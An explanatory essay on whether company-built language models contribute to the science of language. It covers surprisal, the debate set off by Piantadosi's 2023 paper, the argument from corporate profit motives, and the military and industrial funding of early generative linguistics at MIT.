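# Whether language models built by companies count as contributions to the science of language

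## What language models are, what linguists want to explain, and how the dispute began

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the largest models and sell access to them, mostly as chat assistants. Linguistics is the scientific study of human language. Since 2023, linguists have argued in print about whether these commercial models contribute anything to that study. Some argue that they do not, partly because the companies seek profit rather than understanding. Others reply that the companies' motives do not determine what people can learn from the models.

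### Predicting the next word

The computational linguist Sophie Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character; whole words will do for an example. Suppose a model gives these made-up probabilities to the words of "The moon rose":

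| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| moon | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| rose | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 16 bits |

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the word was half as probable. A word with a probability of 1/8, or 2⁻³, therefore has a surprisal of 3 bits. The probability of the sentence is the product of the three probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of the three surprisals. If the last word were "sneezed", with a probability of 1/16,384, that word would have a surprisal of 14 bits and the sentence 25. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language moment by moment, use surprisal to predict how long readers will spend on a word.

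Claude Shannon's n-gram models of 1948 got their probabilities by counting, for example, how often "rose" follows "the moon" in a large body of text. Current models are neural networks, which compute the probabilities from parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. In training, the program predicts each next token of a real text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over billions of repetitions, the average surprisal of the text falls. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the network. Most large models now use a 2017 design called the transformer, which processes a sequence in parallel and so avoids earlier networks' bias towards words that are close together.

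This training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. That is enough for many tasks. In Hao's example, a good model given the string "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:" will most probably continue with an Italian translation. But a base model given a question may continue with five more questions, because quizzes and exam papers look like that. To make a chat product such as ChatGPT, a company trains the base model further on dialogues in which an assistant follows instructions and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The model's probabilities then reflect both how people write and what the company wants its users to read.

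A model's quality depends heavily on its size and on the amount of text and computing power used to train it, all of which cost money. Large models are generally too expensive for universities to train from scratch, as Hao notes, so the largest ones come from companies.

### What linguists want to explain

Generative linguistics, which Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, explains language by a system of rules or operations in the speaker's mind. It aims to explain linguistic competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, as distinct from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. An English speaker who loses track of a long sentence and picks the wrong verb form has made an error in performance but still knows English.

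In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, the linguist Cristiano Chesi (2025) sets out what a theory of competence has to do. Speakers accept "The author that the senators hurt is good" but reject the same sentence with "are", although the plural "senators" is nearer to the verb. A theory is observationally adequate if it makes this distinction correctly for all of the infinitely many sentences of a language. It is descriptively adequate, in Chesi's version of the term, to the extent that it captures more of the data with fewer instructions. In Minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's programme, the main instruction is an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a set. "Alice scolds Bill" becomes {Alice, {scolds, Bill}} because the verb combines with its object before the subject joins them. This kind of nested structure allows "is" to agree with "author" despite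 the words between them.

A theory has explanatory adequacy if it also explains how a child could arrive at such a grammar. Children seem to know more about their language than their experience could teach them, and Chomsky concluded that part of this knowledge is innate. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus, and they call the innate part universal grammar. Universal grammar is supposed to be specific to language and to humans, and to determine which languages are possible. When generative linguists ask whether a language model contributes anything, they usually mean whether it helps explain competence, universal grammar or acquisition.

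Many linguists ask other questions. Martin Haspelmath (2025), in *Some remarks on goals and achievements of theoretical linguistics*, expects linguists to keep comparing languages because people everywhere are interested in linguistic diversity, and he concludes that the generative claims about innate knowledge have not held up. Usage-based linguists look for the sources of grammar in the language people hear and produce. Others study language in society; Hao mentions work on discrimination, pop culture and social media. Generative linguists also differ in the questions they ask. Martina Wiltschko (2025), in *Generative Interactions*, describes a generative programme that covers acquisition, variation between languages and the language of interaction. So even if models were no help with universal grammar, that would not show that they are no help to linguistics as a whole.

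### "Colorless green ideas"

Linguists were arguing about whether probability could explain grammar long before ChatGPT. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, and Chomsky assumed that neither they nor any part of them had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore have to rule out both as equally remote from English. Yet speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is different from being probable, and generative linguists went on to describe language with formal systems of rules and structures.

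The step about statistical models rests on an assumption that Fernando Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, brought into the open: that a model must give zero probability to whatever its training text lacks. Statisticians already had methods for setting some probability aside for unseen events, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good's appeared in print in 1953. Pereira then tried the pair on a very simple model trained on newspaper text. The model sorts words into 16 hidden classes and predicts each word from the one before it by way of those classes:

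P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(next word | class) × P(class | previous word), summed over the 16 classes.

Pereira's model can assign a reasonable probability to "green ideas" even if the phrase never occurs in the newspapers it was trained on, as long as words that behave like "ideas" often follow words that behave like "green". It gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal, a difference of 17 to 18 bits of surprisal. Using a cruder method based on the three-word sequences in each string, the linguist Jon Sprouse and colleagues (2018) found a ratio of about 38 and granted that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. Pereira's figure is better evidence than the same test on a current model would be, because the sentence is now so famous that any large collection of web text contains it many times.

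Hao thinks the refutations miss Chomsky's point. On Hao's reading, Chomsky was criticizing a theory of learning that did not explain how a learner gets from sentences heard to sentences never heard. Since every language model embodies some account of this, Hao sees no real disagreement between the two sides. This reading is generous, because Chomsky's text refers to "any statistical model for grammaticalness", but it preserves the part of his argument that has lasted, the distinction between probability and grammaticality.

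Current language models can give an ungrammatical string a higher probability than a grammatical one. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, compare the probabilities of two strings under GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. "Snails died the old" has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common.

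In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) propose that the probability of a string depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", as one would expect given that Earth has only one moon. To see the effect of grammar, researchers have to hold the message nearly constant. They can do this with a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not. For example, they can test whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In the results that Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 gives the correct verb the higher probability every time with plural subjects and in 79% of cases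 with singular ones. People get such sentences right 85% of the time.

Some critics object that speakers can tell a sentence is wrong without comparing it to another, and that a model with real grammatical knowledge should show a cut-off in probability between good sentences and bad. Hu and colleagues answer that no such cut-off should exist, because a sentence's probability also depends heavily on how likely its message is. Across 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, they found that probability separated good and bad sentences poorly when they were unpaired, but that within pairs the differences in probability followed the differences in human judgements. These results justify comparing sentences in pairs, but leave open what a model that passes such a test has learned.

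### The exchanges since 2023

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that large models had undermined virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language. Piantadosi said the models learn grammar from text prediction alone, without the built-in principles that generative linguists had thought necessary, and called them "genuine theories of language". The paper appeared on LingBuzz, an open archive that generative linguists use, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Hao argues that commercial success prompted the attack more than any new idea did, since OpenAI had shown its text generators as early as 2019.

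Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied with four arguments in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. First, they argue that children learn from far less data than models do. A child hears at most about ten million tokens a year, and at that rate would need thirty thousand years to hear the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. Second, we can learn roughly as much about the human mind from models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes. Third, models predict without explaining, whereas a linguistic theory can explain why we should not expect to find a language whose verbs agree with whichever noun comes third in the sentence. Fourth, judging whether a model matches human ability requires a theory of that ability, which generative linguistics supplies. In a section on models as corporate products, they also warn that companies aim to make a profit, while scientists aim to understand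 language.

Chesi's paper appeared in 2025 as the target article of an issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*. Chesi works in the Minimalist tradition but calls Piantadosi's dismissal of it "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it". At a meeting in Pavia in 2013, leading syntacticians had tried to draw up a common list of open problems and could not state them within one consistent framework. Chesi asks for complete formalisation and a shared set of test sentences. The issue's contents page, in LINGUIST List's *36.2980, TOC* (2025), lists twelve replies. Gillian Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, asks whether the models are a rival theory that should displace the earlier ones. Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in *No*, call them useful tools that cannot be compared to linguistic theories.

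Chesi (2025) closes the issue with *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling*, which sorts the replies into three arguments. One, which Chesi calls "Divergent Goals," is that generative linguistics studies the mind, while large models are mainly commercial tools. Chesi also complains that critics confuse a trained model with its architecture, the design of the network before training. The trained model resembles an adult's finished grammar, while the architecture resembles the capacity a child starts with and is the better candidate for a theory. Chesi concludes that "this is not the end of generative linguistics."

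The largest exchange came out in 2026 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a target article together with commentaries and a response. The target article, by Futrell and Mahowald, had been online since July 2025. It argues that models do not replace linguistic theory but do force linguists to rethink old arguments about learning. Twenty-five commentaries followed. Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, traces many of the objections back to 1957. Critics reason that language has structure, that models learn from strings of words, that Chomsky showed string statistics to be insufficient, and that models therefore cannot capture language. The last step does not follow, because children learn from a stream of sound and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Finding out whether a given network has learned structure takes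 experiments.

### Three positions, and three things to judge

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, divide the parties to the dispute into three groups. Insulationists hold that language models are irrelevant to the study of human language, eliminativists hold that models can replace linguistic theory, and conciliationists hold that models are useful for testing and refining it. They classify Piantadosi as an eliminativist, Kodner and colleagues as insulationists, and Futrell and Mahowald as conciliationists.

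These labels are useful but slightly oversimplified. Kodner and colleagues accept that neural networks are useful predictive tools in the sciences, but they reject treating a tool as a theory. Some commentators also do not believe in Futrell and Mahowald's middle way. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz (also an author of the 2023 reply) wrote that this "centrism is an illusion".

Part of the confusion arises because the disputants apply the word "contribution" to different things. One is a model such as GPT-2, a set of parameters that a company produced. Another is the claim that GPT-2, or the architecture behind it, amounts to a theory of language. That claim could be false even if the model is very useful. A third is research on models, such as the study of GPT-2 and other models by Hu and colleagues, who work at universities. A person can reject the claim and still value the research, as Onea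 and colleagues come close to doing.

Not all language models come from companies. The non-profits EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have released Pythia and OLMo, respectively, with fully public training pipelines. Many linguists also train their own small models, and Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity for each costs about 36 cents.

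## The argument from corporate goals, premise by premise

The argument from corporate goals is that language models, or research on them, are unfit for the science of language because the companies that make the models seek profit and not understanding. Kodner and colleagues set it out in about a page, under the heading "Corporate 'Science'", as part of a longer case that a language model is not a scientific theory. With the steps numbered, it goes roughly like this:

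1. Companies make most large language models, because training one costs so much.
2. Companies want to increase their profits. Scientists want to understand language.
3. To protect their profits, companies keep architectures and training data secret, keep changing their models, steer what the models write, and announce results in press releases instead of peer-reviewed papers.
4. Scientists need to replicate results, to look inside whatever they are studying, and to rely on what its maker tells them about it.
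5. Therefore today's large models are commercial products and not scientific ones, and it is dangerous to use them for science.

Kodner and colleagues leave step 4 mostly unstated, though they do complain that the models violate the best practices of open science. Without this step, nothing follows from the difference in goals. A company could seek profit and still publish its data, its code and every version of its model. Step 2 would still be true, but there would be little left to object to. Kodner and colleagues seem to accept this, since they grant that open models such as Meta's Llama 2, whose parameters anyone can download, mitigate some of the problems. Meta is as much a business as OpenAI, so releasing the parameters would not help if the objection were to profit-seeking itself. Kodner and colleagues add that Meta documented the model poorly and gave little or no access to its training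 data.

Kodner and colleagues draw an analogy with buying a used car. The salesperson wants a sale and the buyer wants facts about the car, so the buyer would be foolish to take the salesperson's word. Car buyers at least have Carfax, an American service that sells vehicle histories. Users of language models have nothing like it, and Kodner and colleagues think companies have bypassed peer review, which might have served the same purpose.

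A company's commercial goals are a good reason to distrust its advertisements, but they don't show that linguists can't learn anything from its models. A mechanic can take a car's engine apart and find out how it works even if the seller lied about the mileage. A linguist who has downloaded a model's parameters can examine the model in the same way, while one who can only type questions into ChatGPT is more like a buyer who can test-drive the car but can't open the bonnet.

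### A warning or a ban?

Hao thinks the passage goes much further and denies that private-sector research should even count as science. The reason Hao attributes to Kodner and colleagues is the sentence about differing goals, but Hao quotes it with cuts. In the full sentence, the corporations are those "creating the models", the scientists are those "trying to probe the models", and the difference in their goals is "one of the dangers of using corporate models for science". This is a warning to scientists who use company models, which would be odd if Kodner and colleagues thought that such use could not be science.

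Hao's reading has some support, but the ban is an inference, and the text supports the milder reading. The quotation marks around "Science" in the heading look like sarcasm, and the passage opens by calling the models a corporate product, "not a scientific one", but that remark is about products, not research. Kodner and colleagues later describe studies of the inner workings of models such as Google's BERT as a step in the right direction, and they regret that researchers can no longer probe the newest models in the same way. They would not regret this if they thought a company's model was off limits to science. They do doubt that studying such models is a sensible way to explain the human mind, for three reasons, only the last of which is about goals: nobody understands how the models work, each will soon be obsolete, and the people who build them have "entirely different goals in mind".

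### How much of the work companies do

Step 1 was true in 2023 and is at least as true now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies alone made 87 (91.6%). Universities made one by themselves and five with companies, and the other two came from elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them.

The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand because they are state of the art, historically important or widely cited. A small model that a linguist trains for one experiment is unlikely to be included. So the figure supports step 1 as a claim about large and prominent models, which is how Kodner and colleagues meant it.

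Research on language technology looks quite different. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, labelled the authors' affiliations on 58,687 papers from the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Over the whole period, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Only 2.68% came from company authors alone, so about nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from a university or another non-commercial institution. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) gives a lower figure, 11% of language-technology papers at top conferences from 2018 to 2022, because it counts only papers that acknowledge direct funding from a large technology company, not those whose authors merely work at one.

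Bosten and Kleinberg's count may now be too low. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language-technology researchers. The share of their papers at ACL venues was close to 80% until 2020 and fell to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Bosten and Kleinberg did not cover those conferences, where some of the best-known company papers appeared. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 is one of them. (It also went through peer review, so the complaint in step 3 about press releases fits GPT-4 better than its predecessor.)

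Companies, then, build nearly all the prominent models but take part in perhaps a third of the published research, mostly with co-authors from outside industry. The fact that companies make the models therefore doesn't show that research on them is corporate.

### Whose goals?

The word "goal" refers to three different things in this debate. The company's motive is to make money. The training objective for a base model is to minimize the average surprisal of the training text. A researcher who uses the finished model aims to answer a question.

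The training objective does not depend on who funds the training. A linguist who trains a small model for 36 cents can minimise the same quantity that OpenAI minimised for GPT-3. The profit motive affects a model through the company's decisions about how large to make it, what text to train it on and, when turning the base model into an assistant, which answers to reward. Commercial influence is probably clearest at this last stage, and researchers have to measure how far it makes a model less suitable for studying people.

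Step 2 contrasts the company's motive with the researcher's, but the two can differ without conflicting. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the probabilities of sentences follow people's judgements of grammaticality, and OpenAI's plans for GPT-2 did not stop them from finding out. Publishers sell newspapers for profit, and linguists have long searched those newspapers for examples and trained models on them, as Pereira did. One might reply that a newspaper contains real human language, while a language model is an imitation that may work on entirely different principles. This is a serious objection, but it concerns what the model is like rather than the company's motive, since the publisher and the AI company both seek profit.

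The "Divergent Goals" argument, which Chesi found in the replies to his target article, is milder because it includes no accusation of secrecy or dishonesty. It contrasts the study of the mind with the making of commercial tools. According to the argument, the people who build models pursue higher benchmark scores, often disregard basic facts about language, and so produce little that a linguist can use.

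Chesi largely agrees about the engineers, and he grants that a formal linguist can find their objective frustrating and reductive. But he doesn't think linguists should therefore stay away. Sandiway Fong, one of the repliers, had compared the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns from limited data, with computing clusters that consume megawatts. Chesi thinks this gives linguists a chance to show that building linguistic ideas into a model lets it do nearly as well with far fewer resources. Linguists can also find faults in the engineers' tests, as Kodner and colleagues did when they pointed out that a model may be able to pass BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs, by using shortcuts.

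Chesi has tried the constructive option himself. In 2024 his team entered the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the team asked what Merge, the operation that joins two items, might do to two such lists. They tried adding the lists, multiplying them in two ways, and joining them end to end and compressing the result to the length of one list. The end-to-end method gave the most accurate predictions.

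The model barely reached the baseline score on BLiMP. Within groups of sentence pairs that test a single phenomenon, however, it made the same choice more than 80% of the time, whether that was the grammatical sentence or the ungrammatical one. Chesi takes this consistency as a sign of some linguistic coherence. A sceptic could fairly object that consistently preferring the ungrammatical sentence shows little grasp of grammar. But linguists designed this network to answer a linguistic question, so if linguists learn little from it, diverging goals are not the reason. By Chesi's count, only two of the 29 papers accepted that year mentioned a generative approach, which suggests that some of the divergence is the linguists' own choice.

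### Four objections that need different evidence

Someone who cites corporate goals against language models may have any of four objections in mind.

The status objection, which Hao attributes to Kodner and colleagues, is that work done for profit is not science. It is the hardest objection to defend. Claude Shannon developed the n-gram model at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company, and Pereira worked at AT&T when he tested "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Anyone who doubts Pereira's result can train the same kind of model and check it.

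The product objection is that a program engineers train for other purposes may turn out quite unlike the human capacity for language. Kodner and colleagues' best reasons for thinking so come from elsewhere in their paper and have nothing to do with profit. For example, GPT-3 has exact access to a stretch of about 2,000 words or word pieces at once, which is nothing like human working memory, and this would be just as true if a charity had built it.

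The access objection is that outsiders cannot inspect the models and so cannot do proper science with them. How true this is depends on the model and the year. It is certainly still a concern, since developers released 80 of the 95 models Stanford HAI classed as notable without their training code.

The trust objection is that nobody should believe what companies report about their own models. Bosten and Kleinberg cite evidence that drug studies funded by pharmaceutical companies tend to favour those companies. They also cite a review of nutrition research in which studies with full industry funding were seven times as likely as studies with none to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. That is a good reason for suspicion, but nobody concludes that drug trials are not science. Many journals require authors to declare their financial interests, and Bosten and Kleinberg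 want the ACL's conferences, which had no such rule, to do the same. A declaration would be a rather weak remedy if the model stayed secret. Even so, distrust justifies checking a claim about a model but not ignoring the model.

These objections usually travel together because the best-known models are both commercial and closed. They separate in cases where the maker, the motive and the degree of openness come in less familiar combinations:

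| Case | Status: is it for profit? | Product: is the model unlike people? | Access: is it closed? | Trust: must we take the maker's word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university linguist studies a company's open model | The model is; the research is not | Possibly | Partly, if the training data are secret | Only about the training |
| A non-profit trains a model and lets nobody inspect it | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
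| A university sells a model but publishes its data, code and parameters | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| A company scientist publishes an experiment that anyone can repeat | Yes | Depends on the experiment | No | No |

The status objection gives strange results in these cases. It rules out the university, where outsiders can check everything, and the company scientist, whose experiment is about as good as scientific practice gets, but not the non-profit, even though outsiders can check nothing about its model. The access objection gives much more sensible results, without reference to profit.

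The product objection applies in much the same way to the first three cases. If next-word prediction produces something too unlike a human speaker, it does so whether a company or a charity trains the model. This objection is potentially the most damaging of the four, because no change in a company's behaviour would answer it. But corporate goals are also nearly irrelevant to it, except where commercial choices about a model's size, its training data or the answers it is rewarded for make it less like a human speaker.

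That leaves the linguist with the company's open model, which is roughly the situation of Hu and colleagues with GPT-2. They read the probabilities off the model themselves, so their measurements do not depend on OpenAI's honesty. A conclusion about learning would depend on it, for instance that a model can acquire some construction without any examples of it in the training text. To show that, a researcher has to know what the training text contained, so public parameters are not enough if the data is secret.

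### Who paid for early generative linguistics

Hao writes that much of the defence money behind early generative linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was for research on machine translation, not for explaining language. If a funder's purposes determine what counts as science, the status objection also applies to that early work, which is a problem for anyone who uses the objection to defend generative linguistics.

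The part about translation is easy to confirm. In the 1950s Chomsky belonged to a group at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics that published its progress reports under the title "Mechanical Translation". In one, Yngve, Chomsky and colleagues gave their basic objective as devising techniques for translating languages by machine, and also mentioned work on the theory of language. In a later report, Yngve, Applegate and colleagues (1960) still put translation first but listed a better understanding of human communication among the group's other aims. Its members thought that adequate translation required detailed knowledge of each language as a system in its own right, and they did not want short cuts that would quickly give partly adequate translations. A translation grant could therefore legitimately pay for research on syntax.

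The part about defence money is weaker. Both reports credit the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to a 1966 report, lists nine grants to MIT's translation project between 1954 and 1964, totalling $911,700, all from the foundation. It also shows the foundation passing Air Force money to Harvard and Central Intelligence Agency money to Georgetown, but no such transfers to MIT's project. The Department of Defense, however, spent $11.9 million on machine translation, about 60% of the federal total. The appendix divides that sum by service and year but not by recipient, so some of it may have reached MIT.

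One of Hao's sources for the claim is a book by Chris Knight, an anthropologist and critic of Chomsky. Robert Barsky, Chomsky's biographer, objected that Knight had presented a translation project as weapons research without explaining what Chomsky contributed to it. In *Contradiction and denial*, Knight concedes that Barsky has a point and that the book did not cover these matters in detail.

Military money also reached generative linguists by other routes. Koerner (1994), in *The Anatomy of a Revolution in the Social Sciences*, quotes a 1971 interview in which Chomsky explained why *Syntactic Structures* and other works acknowledged defence agencies. Chomsky said that MIT paid only 30 or 40% of his salary and that most of the rest came from the Defense Department, which did not look closely at the projects it supported. Koerner also reprints the acknowledgement from a 1964 paper by Jerrold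 Katz in defence of Chomsky's approach. Katz thanked the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and NASA, among others, and noted that the Air Force had neither approved nor disapproved of the paper. So Hao is right that defence money supported early generative linguistics and that some of that work was done within a translation project. But the surviving figures do not show that the money for linguistics was the translation project's money.

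Some of the people around these grants did have military uses in mind. Science and Revolution's *The MITRE Corporation's project to use Chomsky's linguistics for their weapons systems* describes a 1965 article by the linguist Jay Keyser, which MITRE, a military research contractor, published. Keyser discussed the limitations of the artificial languages that officers used to control their computers, and proposed using a form of English instead. It is less clear how seriously the linguists took this. Science and Revolution's *Chomsky's students recall their time at the MITRE Corporation* quotes a former student who was "not sure that anybody believed" the official story that generals sheltering underground would need computers that understood English.

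Industry contributed money too. Another of the MIT group's *Mechanical Translation* reports contains an early form of an argument that became famous in *Syntactic Structures*, that English is not a finite-state language, meaning one that a device with a fixed number of internal states could produce from left to right. The report's footnote credits the National Science Foundation and a grant from Eastman Kodak, the camera and film company.

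The report starts with an artificial language in which every sentence is a string of a's and b's followed by the same string backwards, such as "abba" or "aabbaa". In "aabbaa", the sixth letter has to match the first, the fifth the second, and the fourth the third. A device therefore has to remember the entire first half of a sentence before it begins the second. A sentence of 2m letters has 2ᵐ possible first halves, so the device needs at least 2ᵐ states, which is 8 for sentences of six letters and 1,024 for sentences of twenty. Since sentences can be of any length, no fixed number of states is enough. The report then turns to English, where clauses can nest inside one another and create similar dependencies.

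Kodak's reasons for paying do not affect whether this proof is valid. Anyone who applies the status objection consistently would have to reject one of the founding arguments of generative linguistics or explain why Kodak's profits are harmless and OpenAI's are not.

There is such a reason, but it does not rescue the status objection. Kodak funded the proof but did not write it, and anyone with the report can go through every step. OpenAI trained GPT-4 itself, decided what text to use and which answers to reward, and withheld the details. A closer parallel would be a defence contractor that wrote a grammar of English in 1960, classified it, and announced that it was the best in the world. Linguists would have had good reason to complain, on much the same grounds as Kodner and colleagues complain about GPT-4. The history of MIT therefore does not weaken the objections about access and trust.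 It also has no bearing on whether a language model resembles a human speaker.

Money can also shape a science without corrupting any particular result. In a 1976 passage that Koerner quotes, James McCawley, a former doctoral student of Chomsky's, argued that government spending lets a school of thought recruit heavily before it has shown that its ideas deserve it. American universities were expanding in the 1960s, and Chomsky's followers got many of the new jobs in linguistics. Commercial money may be having a comparable effect on language models. Kodner and colleagues observe that large, well-funded teams invest far less in learning from small amounts of data, as children do, than in learning from enormous amounts. Linguists can learn a good deal from the models companies have built while regretting that companies had no reason to build other kinds.

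## Whether explanation is the only purpose of a science of language

The status objection excludes research done for profit on the ground that companies do not aim to understand language. It therefore also needs the premise that work counts as science only if it aims at explanation. Hao thinks generative linguists assume something like this, and calls it the "explanatory telos" (*telos* is Greek for purpose). Hao describes the assumption as "the singular purpose of generative linguistics is to explain language to generativists". Without the jibe "to generativists", this is the explanation-only view, that the sole purpose of linguistics is to explain language.

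Hao attributes this view to linguists who do not quite state it. Kodner and colleagues write that the role of a scientific theory is "to elucidate and explain", but a science contains more than theories. They even count models that forecast weather and pandemics as "tools in the scientific toolbox". Chesi, replying to Hao and the other commentators, calls explanation the central goal of generative linguistics, which is weaker than calling it the only one. The status objection depends on explanation being the only goal, because work with another goal can still belong to a science whose central goal is explanation.

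### What a narrow purpose costs

Hao's case against the view begins with a historical example. In a 1984 book, the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that Louis Pasteur's ideas succeeded in nineteenth-century France because they were useful to doctors, public health officials and colonial authorities. Microbes explained fermentation and contagious disease, but Latour argued that this would not have been enough. On his account, hygienists already had countless rules for preventing disease, and they used the microbe to decide which ones mattered. Army doctors supported the ideas because they wanted fewer sick soldiers. Private doctors hesitated because reporting contagious patients meant breaking their confidence, but they accepted the ideas when the new science gave them diagnostic tests and vaccines.

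Hao thinks generative linguists have neglected this side of science and lost funding as a result. The linguist Frederick Newmeyer reported that their defence funding "came to a complete halt" once the US government required them to demonstrate military relevance. Hao also cites a 1975 report that the Ford Foundation refused to fund generative research because the researchers had isolated themselves from the world outside language and concentrated on abstract, formal theories.

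Hao also argues that linguists who seek only explanations may end up with worse ones. People judge an explanation partly by whether it makes them feel that they understand. A simple analysis does this more readily than a complicated one, and a linguist can simplify an analysis by leaving details vague and setting awkward data aside. Linguists who care only about explanation therefore have an incentive to be vague. Hao thinks this is one reason Minimalism has the loose ends that Chesi complained about, and Chesi agrees that vagueness can make a theory seem to explain more than it does.

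The incentive to be vague is probably real, but it may come from having no measure of explanation rather than from wanting explanations. Physicists also want explanations, and they write equations. Chesi's remedy is to keep the goal and measure the theories, since a linguist who has to write out the rules and count the symbols gains nothing by being vague. He illustrates it with two tiny grammars that Chomsky once compared. The first allows the phrases Y W B and Y W, and the second allows B W Y and Y W. (Y could be a verb, W its object and B an addition such as "in the library".) The grammars have the same number of rules and symbols, but Chomsky held that only the first gives a genuine explanation, because it captures the fact that B is optional. Chesi reaches the same verdict by counting, because the first grammar can be shortened to a single rule, Y W (B), while the second can't be shortened.

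### Treebanks, the Federal Reserve and expensive models

People with other goals also do work that would-be explainers need and are unlikely to do themselves. Hao gives three examples.

A treebank is a large collection of sentences, each with an analysis of its structure. The entry for "Alice scolds Bill" might record that "scolds" and "Bill" form a verb phrase and that "Alice" is its subject. A linguist learns nothing from one such entry. The hard part is analyzing thousands of sentences within one consistent framework, including ordinary sentences that nobody writes articles about. Computational linguists build treebanks for use in language technology, yet Hao considers them the most thoroughly worked-out syntactic formalisms. One group of these treebanks even uses a formal version of Minimalism.

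This is close to Chesi's argument that when two incompatible fragments of a theory each account for a different generalisation, linguists should replace them with one theory that covers both generalisations. A theorist who writes about one construction at a time can overlook such a conflict for years, but somebody who has to analyse ten thousand sentences with one grammar will probably find it much sooner.

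Hao's second example is the economic model that the US Federal Reserve uses to inform policy. Hao calls it a model of the global economy, but the source Hao cites, *The FRB/US Model* by Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), describes a model of the US economy. According to *Fiscal Policy and the Inflation Target* (2014), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, the model has about 500 variables and 170 estimated equations, and its purpose is to support policy advice rather than to explain the economy to readers. Officials can use it to estimate the effects of higher government purchases. If purchases rise by 1% of GDP and interest rates stay fixed, GDP in the model is 0.99% higher after one year and 1.22% higher after three.

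Kodner and colleagues cite the Federal Reserve for the opposite purpose, pointing out that economic policy rests on theories and not just on massive predictive models. Both sides are partly right. The core of the Fed's model is standard theory, in which firms plan their hiring and investment while facing costs whenever they change course. But where such theory fits the data badly, the modellers add terms that fit better. For example, they assume that about a quarter of consumer spending comes from households that spend extra income immediately instead of planning ahead. Brayton and colleagues say that historical data shape the model more than they shape a typical, more theory-driven model.

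The model therefore shows that people can do serious economics in order to give advice. It is a weaker precedent for language models, because economists wrote its equations and can say what each one is for, whereas nobody wrote the billions of parameters in GPT-3.

Language models are Hao's third example. Companies could afford to train the large ones and universities could not. Hao credits the models with the study of prompting and of the effects of size, a sharper debate about the poverty of the stimulus, and a better understanding of how people process sentences as they read. The study of prompting is weak evidence that the models contributed to the science of language, since it is largely research on the models themselves. The gains on learning and reading would be contributions, if they hold up. The expense explains why a company rather than a university built GPT-3, but it doesn't show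 that linguists needed a model that large.

### Success, knowledge and accident

Even if Latour is right about Pasteur, microbes would have caused disease whether or not anyone in France found the idea useful. Latour's history explains why people adopted the theory, but the reasons for believing it came from experiments. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina also objected that Latour's account is circular, because he uses people's interests to explain which causes they join, but infers those interests from the causes they join. Such an account could fit the success of a false theory just as well.

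The "end" of generative linguistics that concerns Hao is one where nobody practises it, not one where its theories are wrong. The social history is good evidence about that kind of end, and Hao does not claim that popularity makes a theory true. The same kind of evidence would be a poor defence of language models, because hundreds of millions of people could use ChatGPT every day without anyone learning anything about grammar.

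Success can contribute to knowledge, because a useful idea attracts people who will notice when it fails, as an army would notice a vaccine that didn't work. But attention can also distort a field. Chesi reports that the linguist Thomas Graf warns that shared benchmarks may direct support to theories that are already popular. These benchmarks may also reward good results on common constructions, although rare ones are often the best test of a theory.

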